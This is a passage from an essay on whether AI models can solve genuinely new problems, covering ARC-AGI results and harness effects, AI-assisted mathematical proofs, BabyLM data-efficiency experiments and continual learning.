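No two ARC-AGI tasks have the same rule. Case and Danger explain that programmers therefore can't write the rules in advance, and that a neural network gets far too few examples of each rule to learn it in the usual way. To keep the test fair, the rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and sameness. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025 with the same format. Its designers removed tasks that a brute-force search could solve, and most of its tasks combine two or more rules. People typically spend a little over two minutes on each task.

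ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is a set of small video games. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, a reset button and seven actions with names like ACTION1. Nothing explains what the actions do or what the goal is. The only feedback is a score that rises when the player clears a level. Rules that held in one level often no longer apply in the next.

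In a game called cd82, for example, the player has to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner of the screen, using ACTION3 to rotate a bucket and ACTION5 to dip it in paint. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 identified what both actions did within six moves but never worked out their purpose, and scored zero. In another game, the model cleared the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. It did not complete the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes.

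The same analysis found that models kept mistaking the new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout and wasted its moves as a result. We would expect this from systems that depend on what their training data covers. The models matched each new game to a familiar one from that data and kept playing it that way despite evidence against the match.

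### From under 1% to nearly 100%

Scores on the first ARC test hardly rose for years, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet gave these figures in a statement quoted by Willison (2024) and called the result surprising and important. The o3 scores came from 100 private tasks, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). But OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training tasks, so its training covered the format and many of the ideas behind the rules, though not the private tasks themselves.

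ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), argued that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by how well their knowledge covered a task. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. In March 2026, The Decoder reported that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were effectively saturated, but that every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

The official score for ARC-AGI-3 rewards efficiency as well as success. It compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). To score 100%, a system has to finish every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. Few people could do that, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates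 from game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the latest results in the table.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | | Zeng and colleagues |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | | ARC Prize |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | | Zeng and colleagues |
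| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | | The Decoder |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | | Faisal |

An earlier report in November had put Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has an even wider gap, scoring 49.8% on the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter.

### What the harness lets a model remember

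The columns differ in what the harness, the software around the model, preserves from one move to the next. Models like Astra reason privately before they act. In July OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

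OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning from move to move and, when the record grew too long, had the model summarize it instead of cutting off the beginning. After these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The adapter that ARC Prize later used for Astra works the same way.

Astra's results suggest that the standard harness partly measures how well a model can rebuild its understanding from notes. With that harness, Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" reasoning-effort setting and 62.7% at the highest, but with the adapter it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

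ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It values the standard harness because all companies' models face the same conditions, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Chollet told The Decoder that general settings are fair as long as they are open to all users and nobody developed them for this test. The adapter's score seems the better evidence on the question of coverage, because the adapter contains nothing about the games and human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

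Some harnesses contribute much more. Zeng and colleagues built one that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. With this harness and no change to their weights, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached about 99% on the public games. *Tycho* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 scores 4.79 on those games with the standard harness. This comparison somewhat overstates the new harness's advantage, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game on which Opus scored below 80 with Fable 5, the stronger model, and kept the better result. They could also study the public games while designing the harness. Still, most of the ability must have been in the models already, and people supplied a method for using it. *Tycho* recommends attributing such scores to the model and harness together.

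### Fewer actions than people

Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels in runs with the adapter. ARC Prize set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so people who gave up don't lower the standard. On average, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level.

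ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, but it now finds that once a leading model has inferred how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Systems that try things at random still need far more actions than a person.

In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened on screen, which a player that had merely recognized a similar game would have little use for.

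The count of actions does not include the thinking a model does between them, which is limited only by its computing budget, or what the model learned before the game began. These omissions are further reasons, besides those ARC Prize gave, to treat the result as progress but not as proof of AGI.

### The December competitions

Astra runs on OpenAI's computers, so outsiders can't check what it was trained on. Conditions are more controlled in the annual ARC Prize competitions, where entrants run their systems offline, on limited hardware and on hidden tasks, and the winners publish their code.

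Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the results of 4 December 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the public leaderboards of the two contests. It uses an open Chinese language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Frieder compressed to fit the hardware. For the grid puzzles, several copies of the model independently write programs that try to turn the first grid in each pair into the second. The system then inspects their solutions and corrects the answers.

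For the games, the system tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, which remain available when the model's context fills up. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, so everything the system learned about a game went into its context and files. At least for games of this size, a system can learn rules that are new to it even though, as Sutton had objected, the weights of language models never change in use.

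The system also had other preparation. One submission in each contest used weights from earlier reinforcement learning, and in the games it switched to them after six hours. Frieder attributes the scores to many choices in design and training, not to any one component.

AlexNot, a symbolic program by Case and Danger, has no neural network and no training data. It looks for the short program that best explains the example grids, using an evolutionary search that repeatedly modifies candidate programs. Hand-written pattern-matchers for features such as shapes and movement guide the search. AlexNot solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. That score would have roughly matched third place in the 2025 competition, although the competition used private tasks.

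Built-in assumptions and search can solve some unfamiliar puzzles without learning from data. Combined with the winning neural system of 2025, AlexNot reached 31.53%. But a year after that system won, the best entries scored near 90%, and the best-documented of them relied on large pretrained models.

### Problems nobody had solved

An ARC puzzle is new to the system, but its designer knows the answer. Nobody knows the answer to an open mathematical problem, so a model cannot have got it from its training data or its developers.

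On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of these results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% and fully solved about 6%. A typical result took around three hours of computing on OpenAI's ordinary service. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts and repaired 14 others, but 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

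One result concerns the prime numbers. Mathematicians have a formula that predicts how many primes there are below a number x, and the accuracy of the prediction depends on where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line, at 1/2. Until October mathematicians knew only that they lie in a strip between 0 and 1, minus a narrowing sliver at the edges. OpenAI's model proved that there are none beyond 7/8, which means that the prediction is wrong by at most roughly

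x^(7/8)

For example, there are about 2 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the new bound limits the error to around 10²¹. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the exponent is 1/2 and the error is around 10¹².

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers confirmed that it proves the expert-vetted version of the hypothesis in the standard Lean library, and ran it through several independently written checkers. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors.

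There was no conventional paper at first. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, so Claude must have written nearly all of it. It is harder to judge how much of the strategy came from Alpöge, so the proof is strong evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together but less clear evidence of what the model can do alone.

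A company can choose which problems to attempt and which results to publicize, so a list it did not choose is a better measure. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

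Most of the AI results are proofs of general statements, which cannot come from checking cases one by one. A fast enough search might find a counterexample without much insight. For example, a single even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes would refute the claim that all such numbers are. But djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. In OpenAI's release, they accounted for 78 of the 372 problems, or 21%.

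### What remains of the coverage explanation

These results rule out the idea that models succeed only when their training data contains the answer or a near copy of it. In mathematics, there was no answer to copy. Near copies could explain an occasional success on the hidden ARC tasks, but they are unlikely to explain scores above 85% in an offline competition.

A critic can argue instead that the models only combined methods that were already in the training data. Leech and colleagues' account of the result on the zeta function gives some support for this. The paper introduces a new technique for sifting numbers, but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

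Another result from the release fits this description less well. It concerns whether any algorithm could always tell if an equation such as y² = x³ − 2 has a solution in fractions. (This one does, since x = 3 and y = 5 works.) Mathematicians had settled the question for whole numbers in 1970, but they were stuck on fractions because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers in terms of fractions. The model's proof does not need such a definition. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers, but he wrote this within days of the release, before anyone could have studied them all.

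Even if every proof turned out to combine known methods, coverage in the sense that worried Chollet and Marcus would not explain the achievement, because specialists had the same methods and had failed for decades to find the right combination. Human mathematicians also get most of their results by combining what others have written. The small models that played Countdown had already recombined four operations in patterns they had not practised, and the proofs show the same ability at a much higher level. A critic could still say that no model has invented a concept as new as calculus was.

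A more serious possibility is that developers have prepared their models for the kind of task, though not for the individual tasks. The winners of the 2025 ARC competition trained on hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles. After March 2026 anyone could practise on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and build more in the same style. Each hidden game would still have its own rules, but the model would have had practice at finding similar ones. This could explain why scores were near zero when the new format appeared and then rose quickly.

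The harness is another possible explanation for those low early scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.79 on the public games with one harness and did far better with another, which suggests that early tests missed some of the ability models already had. The next version of the test, ARC-AGI-4, may help separate these explanations. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch it in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not only the use of known ones. If models score well in the first week, with a harness that preserves their reasoning, practice on the format can't be the reason. If they start near zero and catch up over six months, practice is probably an important reason for the improvement.

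### How much is due to pretraining

All the leading systems combine pretraining on text with reinforcement learning, and most also reason at length when they answer, so their scores reflect the combined effect of these methods. Measuring what pretraining contributes would require training a model like Astra without it, or testing the pretrained model before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI has published neither comparison for Astra.

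Small experiments show that a model can gain some skill at ARC puzzles without training on internet text. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles, including the example pairs from the test tasks but not the test answers. The network solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 public test but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights and no pretraining reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in the 2026 competition.

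We can't attribute the whole difference between 35.69% and the winner's 91.25% to pretraining, because the larger systems also have more weights, use more computing and can write and test programs. Pretraining helps with programming, since the models learned much of it from published code, but reinforcement learning on programming tasks helps too. For the mathematical results there isn't even a rough comparison, because nobody has trained a system to solve research problems without starting from human writing.

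The value of long reasoning is also unclear. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% on the games even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". But that run cost $23,457, compared with $17,332 at the highest setting, so the model may have done the work outside its reasoning phase.

The 2026 results support the view that machines can learn to solve new problems without a person writing the rules, whether the ability came from pretraining or reinforcement learning, since both are forms of learning. They give weaker support to the expectation that ever more text will lead to general intelligence, because they can't show that most of the systems' ability came from text. They are equally compatible with Silver and Sutton's forecast that systems would reach new theorems through their own attempts, at least if those systems may start from text.

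Grid puzzles, games with a score and formal proofs also differ from most work in that a program can check whether the answer is right. This makes the results unusually trustworthy and lets developers give a model any amount of practice with reliable rewards. ARC Prize's summary of the year, as Faisal relays it, is that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalized them. Formalizing a problem takes a good deal of hard thinking. The Riemann hypothesis had a precise statement for 167 years before the proof, whereas a doctor with a puzzling patient, or a government drafting a treaty, has to decide what the problem is and may never learn whether the answer was right.

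## How much data and experience learning takes

Learning efficiency can refer to how much data it takes to train a model, or to how much experience the finished model needs to master each new task. People often conflate the two when they argue about efficiency. A learner can need a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a person who has spent twenty years growing up can learn a card game in ten minutes.

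### A child's words and a model's

A 13-year-old may have met only about 100 million words, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). Moonshot AI built Kimi K2.5, one of the leading open-weight models of early 2026, by training an earlier model on about 15 trillion further tokens of text and images, as the model card *Kimi-K2.5* (2026) states. Dividing one by the other gives

15,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 150,000

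and this leaves out whatever the earlier model had already taken in. Other disclosed counts are similar. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, and *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report from August, gives 12.5 trillion. A token of English text is about three quarters of a word, so in words the ratio is nearer 110,000. At the child's pace, reading that much would take almost one and a half million years.

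The ratio of a model's training text to the language a child receives overstates how inefficiently the model learns, because the two learn different things. Much of the training text goes toward breadth that no 13-year-old has, such as the ability to discuss tax law in forty languages. A fairer test gives a model only as much language as a child gets.

The BabyLM contest has done this every year since 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller class, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps both limits for the latest round. The standard corpus includes 29 million words of talk with children, along with children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. The rules in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) give the models one advantage over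 children by letting them go through the 100 million words ten times.

The usual test is BLiMP, 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys to the shed are missing" and "The keys to the shed is missing". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports a best score of 81% from 10 million words and 86% from 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%. Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on this test. For common grammar, then, training on trillions more tokens improves scores very little.

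They seem to matter more for rarer constructions. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, you move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner that moves the first "is" produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on up to 100 million words hardly beat chance on such questions, whatever text they had learned from. Children have roughly adult grammar by age five, after about 50 million words.

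Some of the contest's organizers view the results more favourably. Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude that models can learn robust generalizations about language from a human-sized corpus, though not yet in the way people do. The BLiMP scores fit that conclusion, but the results on questions do not. Progress has also slowed. In 2025, no entry in the 100-million-word class beat the previous year's winner overall. The simplicity of the speech that children hear does not appear to explain how they learn from so little data. Models trained on 4.3 million words of it did no better on BLiMP than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia.

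### What evolution could have handed down

Joscha Bach thinks the size of the corpus is a sign that something is wrong with the method. He told Musser in September 2026 that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than us and would have "read far less than us", yet would learn and reason much better. People don't meet that standard, but his objection requires only the weaker claim that a general intelligence should learn about as efficiently as a person.

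The usual reply is that children don't start from nothing, because evolution has been preparing their brains for hundreds of millions of years. The size of the genome limits how much evolution could have passed on. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or under 800 megabytes, for the whole body. The brain alone has very roughly 100 trillion connections, about 16,000 for every bit in the genome. The genome therefore can't contain a wiring diagram of the brain, let alone the equivalent of trillions of words. OpenMined's estimate of more than 10⁵⁰ operations measures how long evolution searched, not how much information it passed on.

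A good learning method would easily fit in 800 megabytes, along with general expectations of the kind Chollet lists, such as that objects last. The code for training a language model takes up far less space than that. So the reply may well be correct, but only if the inheritance is compact, and in that case engineers could in principle find something like it. The inheritance would then explain why children need so little text, and Bach would still be right that much more efficient learning is possible.

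The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, doubts that the inheritance helps so much. Some prey animals can walk within hours of birth, while a human baby takes more than 5,000 hours to start crawling. This is good evidence against humans inheriting ready-made skills, but weaker evidence against their inheriting a method of learning, which might well look unimpressive at first.

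### What a count of words leaves out

Another reply is that children learn from far more than words. By a common rough estimate, each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, a child who is awake for twelve hours a day receives about 80 terabytes through one eye in four years. That is more than the model's training data, since fifteen trillion tokens at about four bytes each come to 60 terabytes.

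Gwern finds this unconvincing because most of what we see is predictable, as when we sit in a room looking at a screen. An image holds only about as much information as a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. People who are blind or deaf also often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, which would be impossible if intelligence depended so heavily on the amount of sight or sound a person takes in.

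That seems right about volume, but a blind child still handles things, moves around and asks questions. Perhaps choosing what to learn next greatly reduces the data a child needs. Gwern doubts this too, since children watch the same video hundreds of times, and he spent weeks of his childhood making Mario jump into a pit because he liked the sound. He adds that training on data from robots has not made models better at other tasks. A few anecdotes and early robot systems can't settle the matter, and neither can BabyLM's class for models that learn from images and text. It received only one entry in 2025, which scored below the organizers' own models.

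### Looking for the waste in the network

Part of the gap may come from the way networks learn. Vakde's small transformer solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after learning from only about 1,000 puzzles, and it cost 67 cents to train and run. At that price, researchers can investigate this by removing a component, retraining the network and measuring how much its performance changes.

| Version of the network | Score |
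|---|---|
| Complete | 44% |
| Position code gives a cell's place in a sequence, not in the grid | 24% |
| No learned label to identify each puzzle | 24% |
| Trained on each puzzle separately | 20% |

Giving the network each cell's position in the grid nearly doubled its score with no extra puzzles. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) takes this idea further by treating the grids as pictures. Its network, a standard type for photographs, learned from ARC data alone and scored 60.4%, close to the average human score. A person attempting an ARC puzzle has known for years that things have neighbours above and below them. Some of the waste therefore comes from making a network learn what a few lines of code could have supplied.

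Assumptions about grids don't help a network learn law. Vakde thinks building in such assumptions avoids the real problem, and dislikes having used altered copies of the puzzles as extra training data.

Gwern proposes a more general change, which is to train an enormous network on a small, varied dataset, with large changes to the weights at each step. This would imitate the brain, which he puts at very roughly 100 trillion adjustable connections, compared with about 0.1 trillion for GPT-3. GPT-3 could memorize whole pages after one reading, while people forget most of their childhood. He suggests that the brain's size and its poor memory for detail help it to find general rules.

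The idea draws on an effect called grokking, which Goedecke explains in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*. OpenAI researchers trained small networks on simple operations such as division. The networks first memorized the examples and failed on new ones. Long after they were getting every example right, they suddenly began to get new ones right too. Training penalized large weights, which favours simple solutions, and doing the division is simpler than storing every answer.

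Nobody knows whether language has such a rule. Goedecke mentions as contrary evidence that neither BabyLM nor an experiment that trained a model with 9 billion weights on limited data has produced a sudden leap. Gwern could answer that these models were too small. The standard BabyLM entry has about 120 million weights, nearly a million times fewer than his figure for the brain.

A better-known result also bears on the proposal. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted a formula for how a language model's loss depends on its number of weights, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

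loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The other letters are constants. Making the network infinitely large removes the middle term but leaves the last one. With DeepMind's constants, an infinitely large model would need about a quarter as much text to reach the same loss as a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. That fourfold reduction is small compared with a 100,000-fold gap. The formula doesn't refute Gwern, because it describes ordinary training, which he wants to replace. But it does mean that his hope rests on an effect seen so far only in much simpler settings, and he labels the idea "unlikely".

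### Learning without changing the weights

At least some of the data used in training gives a model the ability to learn new tasks afterwards from little data. BabyLM's organizers wanted to test entries by putting the task in the prompt, which would have taken less computation than further training. They gave up because models trained on so little data don't reliably learn from the prompt alone (in-context learning). Charpentier and colleagues cite research showing that the parts of a network that in-context learning relies on develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is at least 25 times what a child hears, but less than a thousandth of 15 trillion tokens.

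If you tell a model that your firm records refunds as negative sales, it can use that sentence when computing every later token, so it gets the next invoice right. A saved note can do the same for an invoice tomorrow. This can work very well. Frieder's ARC system kept its confirmed rules in files, and Astra needed fewer actions than people on most levels of the ARC games.

But a file holds only what someone has managed to put into words, so it is a poor way to store a skill like recognizing Patel's macrophages. Fifty corrections a day at 40 tokens each also add up to half a million tokens in a working year. Either the model processes them all again for each task, or the software picks out a few and may miss the one that matters.

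Sutton raised a deeper objection in the Sequoia Capital interview, pointing out that a language model got its concepts through changes to its weights and that this process should continue. A model can use notes to combine concepts it already has, but it is unclear whether notes can also give it a really new one. The ARC games don't settle this, because a player can describe their rules in terms of familiar things like walls, keys and guards.

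### Why further training can erase old skills

The obvious solution is to keep training the model while people use it. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new ruins what a network already knew. A network with two weights is enough to show how it happens. Its output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

For the first task, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 2, so the network learns w₁ = 2 and leaves w₂ at 0. In the second task, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 5. The network's output is 2, which is 3 too low. Because the inputs are equal, ordinary training raises each weight by 1.5. The network now gets the second task right (3.5 + 1.5 = 5), but its answer to the first has changed from 2 to 3.5.

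Weights of 2 and 3 would have handled both tasks. One way to find them is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones so that training corrects any damage. Moonshot did something similar on a vast scale for Kimi K2.5. It added sight to a language model by continuing its pretraining on a mix of text and images, so the model kept practising language while it learned to see. Large models can keep learning this way, but here it took 15 trillion tokens and a company to organize the training.

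Learning from one person's corrections as they arrive is much harder. Khurram Javed told Sequoia Capital that updating a whole model on a single example badly damages its earlier knowledge, which is why Cursor pools data from many users before each update. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" and has two remedies in mind.

- **A separate step size for every weight.** The step size sets how far a weight moves in response to an error, and the network would learn the right one for each weight. In the example, if w₁ barely moves, w₂ does nearly all the adjusting and ends up close to 3, and the first task survives.
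- **Continual backpropagation.** Backpropagation is the standard method for working out how each weight should change. It starts from random weights, and Sutton says that long training uses up the variety they provide, so the network gets worse at learning anything new. His group's version keeps adding units with fresh random weights, and ordinary training then determines which of them are useful.

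The second remedy mainly addresses a network's loss of the ability to learn new skills, which can happen even if it keeps all its old ones. Sutton hopes that combining the two remedies will produce far better continual learning within a couple of years. For now this is a research plan, which he and Javed have not yet demonstrated in a large language model.

### Which learner to measure

If general intelligence means how many tasks a system can do and how well it does them, then how much data it takes to train a model doesn't matter. Under Chollet's definition, whether it matters depends on whether we count the untrained network or the finished model as the system. The untrained network is roughly like a newborn, and the finished model is like an adult. When we say that a person learns fast, we nearly always mean an adult, and we don't count the years she spent learning to talk.

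A newborn human learns far more efficiently than an untrained model, at least on the harder parts of grammar. When an adult is compared with a trained model, the result now varies with the task, and the model sometimes does better. Bach's objection therefore counts against the training method, not the generality of the trained model. It still matters to whether the method can reach general intelligence, because there aren't trillions of tokens to train on for some things people do, such as practicing a trade that nobody writes about or speaking a language with a few hundred speakers.

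Current models do worse under definitions of general intelligence that require learning to last. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories, and a model that masters a task in ten minutes but retains none of it fails that requirement. We could measure how much saved notes make up for this by giving a model and a new employee the same job and comparing each one's performance on the hundredth day with its performance on the first.
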